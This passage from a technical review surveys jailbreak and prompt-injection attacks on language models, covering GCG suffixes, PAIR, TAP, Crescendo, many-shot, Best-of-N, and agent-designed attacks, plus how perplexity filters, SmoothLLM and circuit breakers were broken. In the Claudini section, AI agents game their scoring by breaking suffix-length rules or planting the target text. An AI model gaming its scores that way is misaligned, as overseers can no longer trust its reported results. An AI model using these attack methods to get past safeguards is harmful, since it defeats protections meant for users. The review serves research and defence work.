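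### One image for many requests

Qi and colleagues had posted similar results shortly before, and their attack was universal. They used PGD to find an image that made a model likely to write 66 derogatory sentences, then gave the model that image with other harmful requests. One version started from a photograph of a panda, like the one in the best-known FGSM example, and kept every pixel within 16 brightness levels of the original. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 complied with 40 requests of four kinds.

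| Request | Ordinary picture | Panda, ε = 16/255 | Image without a limit | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a group of people | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to all humans | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation or advice about crime, so the image had evidently weakened the model's refusals in general. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests in two categories when shown an ordinary picture.

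For the text attack, Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt's search to find 32 tokens, which take up as much of the model's input as one image. This attack needed about twelve times as much computation as the image attack and mostly did worse, partly because text offers far fewer possible inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ forms, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10¹²⁸ combinations.

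The adversarial images also worked, to varying degrees, on models other than the ones they were made on. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 gave toxic continuations to 9.2% of test texts without an attack. This rose to as much as 20.6% with an image made on another model, and to 52.3% with an image made on LLaVA itself.

DiffPure cleans an image by adding noise and then removing it with an image generator. Against the strongest perturbations, it cut the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations that were toxic from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the rate for an ordinary picture. With the faintest perturbation, two of the three noise settings left the rate at 48% or more, compared with 53.6% before cleaning. Qi and colleagues warn that an adaptive attack might also defeat the defence.

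Images have remained the main way to attack multimodal language models. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 58 of 65 studies used images or video.

### GCG: testing the gradient's suggestions

Carlini and colleagues had predicted a better text search, and within weeks Zou and colleagues, who included Carlini, published one called *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG). It leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for a *suffix*, a string of tokens to add after the request.

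The attacker needs a loss to minimise, but a request has many possible answers, and the attacker can't write them all down. GCG therefore aims only for an agreeable opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how the film ends". The loss is

L(suffix) = −log p(opening | request, suffix)

where p is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. If the opening had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, p would be 0.36 and the loss 1.02. The attack relies on the tendency that Wei and colleagues had described, for a model that has begun to agree to carry on. Aiming for "Sure" alone would be risky, because the search might find a suffix that changes the subject to something the model is happy to discuss.

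GCG then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, use HotFlip's estimate to shortlist the tokens that should lower the loss most.
3. Pick a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, each changing one token.
4. Run the model on each resulting suffix and keep the one with the lowest loss.

A toy example shows why step 4 matters. Suppose the film chatbot's vocabulary has five words, the suffix is "lamp lamp" and the loss is 2.0, which gives the opening a probability of about 14%. The gradient for "lamp" at the second position is 0.4. HotFlip estimates the change in loss by subtracting the old word's gradient from the new word's.

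| New word | Gradient | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| river | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| seven | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| green | 0.6 | 2.2 | Not tested |

With a shortlist of three, GCG tests "cloud", "river" and "seven". "Cloud" has the best estimate, but swapping it in would raise the loss and lower the opening's probability to 10%. GCG picks "seven", which raises the probability to 30%. The estimate is therefore useful for making the shortlist but unreliable for choosing the final word. GCG may also miss good words, because it doesn't compute the true loss for words outside the shortlist, such as "green".

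Most of GCG's method came from earlier work. HotFlip supplied the estimate of each swap's effect, Wallace and colleagues had used it to find universal triggers, and AutoPrompt had already tested a shortlist of swaps by running the model. But AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, while GCG compares swaps across all positions with the same number of model runs.

That small change had a large effect on success rates, which the table gives for suffixes of 20 tokens. In the first row, the model had to produce a given harmful string exactly. In the last, the researchers optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

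| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix for new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

On Llama 2, a suffix shared across many requests did better than suffixes made for individual requests. This is surprising, since the shared suffix has to work on many requests instead of one. Averaging over many requests may give the search a more reliable gradient.

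Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had found such an attack earlier because research on text had concentrated on classifiers, where an altered text, unlike a jailbreak prompt, has to keep its meaning.

### From open models to commercial chatbots

To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the losses and gradients for several requests, as the trigger search had done for several texts. It starts with one request and adds the next when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start. Suffixes made for a single request also seem to be somewhat universal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 such suffixes, made on a small Google model. Most also worked on some other requests, though their strength varied widely.

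The attacker can also add up losses from several models, as Liu and colleagues had done with image networks. Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked.

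| Model | Request alone | Asking for "Sure, here's" | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(The paper's text gives 53.6% for GPT-4. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous, because an attack counted if any of eight replies complied.)

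The result was striking because the researchers had no access to these models' parameters. But Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it an unusually good surrogate for OpenAI's models. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it may exaggerate the difference in robustness between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Biggio's group and Papernot's had also trained their surrogates on the target's outputs.

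Transfer also got worse if the search ran too long. In a 500-step search, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then fell, although the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised to the models used to make it.

Parts of some suffixes looked like garbled instructions to begin the response with an agreeable phrase, the behaviour that the loss rewarded. But Carlini warned in a Harvard lecture, as summarised by a student, Cakar, that it is easy to justify any string after the fact and very hard to form a testable hypothesis about why particular tokens work.

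### How general is the attack?

Later studies found the transfer much less reliable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search three times for each of the original combinations of models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They used a classifier to judge the replies and measured how much each suffix increased the rate of harmful ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The average increase was zero for Llama 2 7B and two other chatbots whose safety training used human or AI preferences between answers.

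Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction. Even searching directly on the 13B version raised the rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, such as Vicuna, were far easier to attack, although some of them had refused nearly every direct request. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for the stronger models, not that none exist.

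Results on newer models are similarly uneven. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model and 5% of those to Llama 3 8B, with full access to both. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used GCG for prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. Strings made on a small Qwen model worked 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

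Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Many researchers checked only for standard refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success, even if it was evasive or irrelevant. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this method with judgements by GPT-4o. On the smallest model they tested, the success rate was 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgements.

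When GPT-4o judged the responses, GCG's success rate fell to 39.9% on a model with one billion parameters and to 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the evidence is weak because they tested only three models, each from a different company and with different safety training. Their study also ran GCG for 200 steps with 100 candidates each, rather than the original 500 steps with 512, so the low rate may partly reflect a weaker search. On requests for harmful computer code, GCG succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.3% of the time.

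The full search takes a lot of computation. For one request and one model, 500 steps of 512 candidates take 256,000 model runs, and optimising over 25 requests and two models can take 50 times as many. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each suffix. However, as with universal patterns for images, the attacker has to run the search only once.

### Readable suffixes

The most obvious objection to GCG was that its suffixes are gibberish, which a program can detect by their *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, answered it with a gradient attack that writes readable text. Changing one word in the middle of a finished sentence usually spoils it, so AutoDAN writes from left to right, as a language model does. For each new token, it uses the gradient and the model's own predictions to make a shortlist,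 then tests the candidates and scores them by

w · log p(opening | text so far, new token) + log p(new token | text so far)

where w sets the weight of the attack relative to readability. Suppose the text so far is "a quiet", and the second term is −2.0 for "village" and −2.1 for "street". If the first term favours "street" by 0.5, "street" wins. After "Once upon a", the second term might be −0.01 for "time" and below −8 for everything else, so the same advantage makes no difference. The attack therefore steers the text mainly where grammar leaves a choice.

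Zhu and colleagues tested single suffixes on new requests to Vicuna, with and without a perplexity filter strict enough to flag 10% of ordinary messages.

| Attack | Perplexity of the suffix | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a penalty for unlikely text | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Ordinary users' messages had a median perplexity of 126, so the filter scored AutoDAN's suffixes as more natural than most real messages. The suffixes also transferred better than GCG's when both attacks used only one small Vicuna model. AutoDAN got GPT-3.5 to comply 66.1% of the time and GPT-4 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. The researchers measured compliance by matching refusal phrases, a method that their own check found overstated success by about 9 to 15 points. The figures also don't show how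 AutoDAN compares with GCG when GCG uses several models, as Zou and colleagues had recommended.

AutoDAN started without any examples of jailbreaks but found strategies that people had already discovered. Some of its suffixes moved the request into a fictional setting or another language, which Zhu and colleagues connect to mismatched generalisation. Others added detailed instructions about format, which they connect to competing objectives. This gives some independent support to Wei and colleagues' account, because the search optimised only for readable text and a high probability that the model would begin its reply agreeably.

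A different attack, also called *AutoDAN* (2023), produces readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm instead of building them token by token. The paper reports that the attack needs less computation than GCG, but still a considerable amount, and that it does poorly against Llama 2 when the developer's instructions are robust.

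## Automated search for jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

GCG swaps one token at a time and needs the model's gradients. People who write jailbreaks by hand write a whole message, read the refusal and reword the message. From late 2023, researchers automated this process and found several other attacks that need no gradients.

### One model attacks another

Perez's group had already used one language model to write test questions for another. PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, also lets the writer read the replies. It uses three models:

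1. The attacker model receives a description of the goal and writes a message.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge model decides whether the reply complies with the request.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker reads the reply and the verdict, notes what to improve and writes a new message.

PAIR can change the whole wording of the message, and it only needs to send messages to the target and read the replies. Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 exchanges per request, each at most three messages long. They compared PAIR with GCG on 100 requests, allowing GCG about 256,000 model runs per request.

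| Target | PAIR, success | PAIR, queries per success | GCG, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | No access to gradients |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 | No access to gradients |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | No access to gradients |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56 | 2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | | No access to gradients |

The query counts leave out the requests on which PAIR failed. The success rates may be too low, because the judge missed many jailbreaks when it was tested. Chao and colleagues had compared six judges on 100 replies that three people had labeled, and chose Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. It counted only 7% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched the human labels most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks.

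*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (tree of attacks with pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes several versions of each message. An evaluator model discards those that seem unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the messages that drew the highest-scoring replies go on to the next round. HotFlip's beam search was similar, but it ranked character swaps by their effect on the loss, while TAP ranks whole messages by the evaluator's scores.

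On GPT-4, TAP succeeded 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with each part removed in turn. When the attacker wrote only one version per round, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

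### Random search guided by probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion returned to editing tokens, but without a gradient, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). They put the request into a fixed set of handwritten instructions and add a suffix of 25 tokens. The search replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes the reply more likely to begin with an agreeable word. Suppose the film chatbot from the GCG example has a 2% chance of starting its reply with "Sure". The search keeps a change that raises this to 3% and undoes one that lowers it to 1%. It tries up to 10,000 changes and can restart up to ten times.

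The attacker needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which some companies' services return. The attack is therefore the text counterpart of score-based attacks on images, particularly Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and Croce had helped design. They chose random search partly because it had worked so well on images.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests for three sizes of Llama 2, for GPT-4o and for R2D2, a chatbot trained to resist GCG. Earlier attacks had reached 61% on R2D2, though on different requests. Some of the success came from the handwritten instructions, which worked every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo without the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted these instructions to some of the other models. The search couldn't run on the Claude models because they didn't return probabilities. The researchers still reported 100% success on them,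 using either transfer from another model or a feature that let users write the start of the reply. On Claude 2.1, however, GPT-4 counted several failures as successes.

### Spreading the request over a conversation

All these attacks put the whole request in one message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, which spreads the request over several messages. The attacker opens with a harmless question about the topic, then asks for slightly more each time, mostly by referring to what the model has just written. If the model refuses, the attacker goes back and rewords the last question. The attacker needs only an ordinary chat window. A filter that checks the user's messages one by one may miss the attack, because each message can look harmless.

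Russinovich and colleagues first tried this by hand on ten tasks, with at most four attempts at each, and succeeded on nearly all of them with every chatbot they tested. They then had a language model write the questions. On GPT-4, this automated version beat four other methods, including PAIR, by 29% to 61%. GPT-4 also judged whether each attack had succeeded. A second judge had to check its verdicts, because its output sometimes stated that the target had completed the task but did not label the attack a success.

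Crescendo works in small steps that build on the chatbot's earlier replies, which become part of its input. It has no real counterpart among attacks on images. The Boundary Attack also moves in small steps, but an image classifier treats every picture separately, so earlier queries don't affect its later answers.

When a model writes the attacks, their success depends on how capable that model is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a fourth method on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, after training the attacker models to stop refusing such work. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

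Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will therefore find it harder and harder to jailbreak new models by persuasion. That may be right, but more capable models have often had better safety training too, and the study couldn't separate their effects. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability scores suggested, so capability can't be the only cause of resistance.

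### Hundreds of examples

During 2023, the longest input a language model could take grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses these longer inputs and involves no search. The attacker fills the input with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, then puts the real request at the end. For the film chatbot, the input would contain hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant gives endings away. The attacker varies only the number of examples and needs no feedback. The standard version requires a programming interface, because ordinary chat websites don't let users insert an invented dialogue.

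On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. Examples from a single unrelated subject failed, but examples from a mixture of unrelated subjects worked as well as examples on the same subject as the request.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a *power law*, a formula in which one quantity depends on another raised to a fixed power. If P is the probability of a harmful reply after n examples, then on average

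−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

where C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task. Take C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Four examples then give a probability of about 2%, 16 give 14%, 64 give 37% and 256 give 61%. Each time the number of examples quadruples, −log P halves.

Models learn harmless tasks from examples according to the same kind of formula. This suggests that the attack exploits *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input, which is also part of what makes language models useful. Larger models in the same family needed fewer examples. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack this way, whereas Panfilov and colleagues found the reverse for attacks that rely on persuasion.

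The formula also shows why ordinary safety training did little to stop the attack. Training raised C but did not reduce the speed of learning, α. If C doubles from 8 to 16 in the example above, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers, writes that modifying the prompt worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law in a later open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

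Many-shot jailbreaking has no counterpart among attacks on image classifiers, since a classifier doesn't learn from its input. The attack is a little like poisoning, except that the misleading examples are in the input instead of the training data.

### Best-of-N

The simplest of these attacks is Best-of-N, from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). It makes random changes to a request that leave it readable, such as capitalizing some letters, and sends the result to the model. If the judge finds that the reply doesn't comply, the attack makes new random changes to the original request, without using the results of earlier attempts. It needs access only to the model's replies. For spoken requests, it varies features such as speed, pitch and background noise.

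With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request had worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A hundred tries were enough for 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, they were enough for 50% and cost $9. Adding many-shot examples reduced the number of tries needed to reach 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. (The paper calls this a 28-fold improvement, but these figures give 22.)

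Random noise, the closest equivalent to Best-of-N in the image experiments, hardly affected classifiers. Best-of-N does better partly because it gets thousands of tries and only one has to work. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged request can get different replies, but this isn't the main reason. Altering the request worked several times as well as resending it unchanged, and the attack still worked when Hughes and colleagues set the models to pick the most probable token each time.

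### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that every try has a 1% chance of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. In general, N tries with a chance p each succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Real attempts are not independent in this way, mainly because some requests are much harder than others, as some scenarios were in Anthropic's prompt injection tests. A failed try suggests that the request is hard, so the next try is more likely to fail too. Suppose 10 out of 100 requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other 90 have none. The average chance is 1%, but after 300 tries at each request only 10% have succeeded, compared with the 95% expected if every request had a 1% chance per try.

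The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this pattern. If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would have meant 99.5% after 1,000, but the measured rate was only 78% after 10,000. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found an extreme case, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every try and a large share failed on all 100.

Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate over all requests roughly follows another power law:

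−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side falls from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.25 at 10,000, so it roughly halves each time N grows tenfold. Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate after 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, and for text their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

The average chance of failure across requests can follow a power law even though the chance of failure on any one request, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential pattern for individual requests in the Best-of-N data. The average falls more slowly because the easy requests soon succeed, and almost all the remaining failures come from the hard ones. For instance, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure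 after N tries is 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law with b = 1. The more requests there are with p close to zero, the smaller b is. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power law is exact. In tests on five open models, the exponent changed slowly as N grew. A forecast for ten times as many tries may still be good enough, but one for a thousand times as many would be risky.

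Tries can depend on each other in other ways. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text messages again, the messages worked about 30% of the time, far more often than a new random version would. Repeated tries of the same message therefore tend to succeed or fail together. In PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, each message depends on the replies to earlier ones, so later tries may have a better chance than the first. But a company that notices hundreds of refused requests can close the account, and then every further try fails.

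### Agents that design attacks

*Claudini* (March 2026, later updated) used AI agents to design search methods, whereas people designed all of the methods above. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of more than 30 published attacks, along with a program that scored new ones under a fixed limit on computation. It then repeatedly read the results so far, wrote a new attack algorithm, ran it and used the score to plan the next one. The agents wrote programs that search for a suffix, as GCG does, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves, as PAIR's attacker model does. These programs need full access to the target's parameters.

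The researchers tested the algorithms on two models built for safety or security. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the attacker's goal was to make it label harmful messages as safe. Meta-SecAlign-70B was adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker tried to make it output one chosen word instead of following the user's harmless instruction.

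| Target | Best earlier method | Best agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 40 new requests | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, 50 new instructions | 82% | 100% |

The second result is more impressive because the agents had developed those algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output random tokens. The earlier methods also had the benefit of a standard tuning program, which had searched for their best settings.

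Even so, the agents mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to revive a search that had stopped improving. They also depended heavily on the library of earlier work. On the random-token task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library, but only got down to 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, although it could still use the internet. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may partly explain why the agents invented so little, because an agent had to run a whole attack before it could learn anything from an idea. Another possible explanation is that the published attacks had never been combined or tuned very thoroughly, so easy gains remained.

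The agents also cheated at times. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and tried many random starting points until one scored well. This lowered the loss on the training example but didn't help on new ones. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target text into the starting input, which gave a very good score without a better algorithm.

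Claudini argues that any new defence should have to survive attacks designed by agents. An agent that writes a new attack for each defence could in principle overcome Tramèr and colleagues' objection that a fixed automatic test can't replace adaptive attacks. Claudini is only limited evidence that agents can do this, because the algorithms it used against Meta-SecAlign weren't designed for that defence. An earlier benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, tested this ability more directly by asking agents to break 75 defences against adversarial examples. The best agents had a success rate of 75% on defences written as exercises, but only 21% on real ones.

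## How language model defences were tested, 2023 to 2026

Many of the first defences for chatbots came from work on images, where researchers had spent ten years proposing defences and breaking them. In September 2023, a few weeks after GCG appeared, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested three kinds of defence from that work on open chatbots: filters that detect an attack, methods that alter the input before the model reads it, and adversarial training. The first two worked much better than they had on images. Researchers took about two years to establish that this was mostly because the attacks were weak.

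### Filtering and rewriting the input

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, so a filter can block messages with a high perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before it)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Because perplexity is an average over all the tokens, a short strange suffix can go undetected in a long ordinary message. Eighty tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by twenty with a perplexity of 100,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 63. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that checks the message ten tokens at a time.

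The ten-token filter caught every GCG suffix but also blocked 9% of harmless messages. The simpler filter missed 1% of the suffixes on one of five chatbots and blocked 6% of harmless messages. Both filters block too many harmless messages for a commercial product.

Jain and colleagues then attacked the filters by adding perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. With a small weight on perplexity, almost all the suffixes passed the simple filter, but only 20% passed the ten-token filter. With a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. On images, an optimiser would normally have evaded the detector and fooled the model easily. The researchers left open whether filters were stronger on text or whether better searches would soon defeat them.

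Better search methods produced attacks that could pass perplexity filters. AutoDAN's readable suffixes did so within months. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a random search that discards any suffix the filter would block, and this change was enough to jailbreak a model with strong safety training. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a prompt injection attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that writes normal sentences. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger the filter.

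In *paraphrasing*, another model rewrites the message before it reaches the chatbot, much as Defense-GAN replaced an image with a generated one. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10%. An attacker who knows which model does the rewriting can attack it too. Using Llama 2 as the rewriter, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged.

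### Voting over random copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Randomly altering a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring its success rate below 1%. Their defence has three steps:

1. Make several copies of the message and change some characters at random in each.
2. Run the chatbot on every copy and judge whether each reply complies with a harmful request.
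3. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies from the winning side.

If the random changes spoil the attack in 80% of copies, a majority vote stops it 94% of the time with five copies and 99% with ten. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of random search attacks to almost zero and also resisted a version of GCG adapted to it.

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing from images, but its guarantee is weaker. The proof assumes that an attack fails once a certain number of its characters have changed, so it doesn't cover attacks that survive such changes. Readable jailbreaks often survive them, because a chatbot can understand a sentence with typing errors. The Best-of-N attack itself works by adding random typing errors.

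*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes SmoothLLM's protection against PAIR as moderate. It points out that random character changes can stop a chatbot from understanding an ordinary question, and proposes rewording the question without changing its meaning.

### Adversarial training and circuit breakers

Adversarial training had been the most effective defence for image classifiers, but it needs a constant supply of new attacks, and a single GCG suffix can take hours to make. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a chatbot on harmful requests written by people. This lowered GCG's success rate only from 96% to 95%.

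R2D2, the Mistral chatbot trained on GCG attacks, resisted them well but did much worse against other attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by not training on particular attacks. They reasoned that there are endless ways to ask for a harmful text, but that the model has to pass through similar internal states each time to write it. Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG.

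Inside a language model, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. The method changes these *representations* using two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. If r is the original model's representation and r′ the new model's, training reduces

a · max(0, cosine of r and r′) on harmful text + b · ‖r − r′‖₂ on harmless text

The first term pushes the new representation of harmful text to be at right angles to the old one. If r is (3, 4), for instance, an r′ of (4, −3) brings this term to zero. The second term keeps everything else as it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. When the trained model begins to write something harmful, its internal state no longer leads to the usual continuation, so the model produces nonsense or a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

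| Attack | Mistral, ordinary safety training | R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Direct changes to the word vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

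The defence hardly affected the models' scores on ordinary tasks, but R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.6 for the Mistral model with ordinary safety training.

A month later, Schwinn (2024) cast doubt on the word-vector results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. A few simple changes to the attack raised its success rate to 100%. This attack needs full access to the model and, like the attacks on chatbots through images, may find vectors that don't correspond to any text, so the result left open whether a written jailbreak could do the same. Schwinn saw a repeat of what had happened with image classifiers, where designers kept overestimating new defences.

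### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The most thorough test of language model defences was *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They objected that designers usually tested a defence with a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. They considered this worse than how image researchers had tested defences ten years earlier.

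They chose twelve defences of four types:

- **Prompting:** three defences add text to the model's input. *Spotlighting* uses markers to set trusted text apart, another defence repeats the user's request after the outside text, and a third adds instructions found by an optimiser.
- **Training:** circuit breakers, Meta-SecAlign and StruQ train the model on examples of attacks or harmful text.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor look for attacks with a separate classifier.
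- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

In all four kinds of attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses them to write the next ones. The *gradient* attack uses GCG to propose texts. The *reinforcement learning* attack uses a language model with no safety training, which gets five tries per session and sees the reply and a score after each. After many sessions, its parameters are adjusted to make it do more of what worked. The *search* attack is a genetic algorithm in which one language model rewrites promising texts and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The *human* attacks came from an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

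Nasr and colleagues used the one or two kinds of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. The table compares five of their results with earlier or simpler tests. The earlier figures for circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign come from their designers. The other comparison figures come from AgentDojo's fixed attack, which Nasr and colleagues ran themselves.

| Defence | Purpose | Success in the earlier or fixed test | Success of the adaptive attack | Kind of attack |
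|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 3.8% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% | Search |
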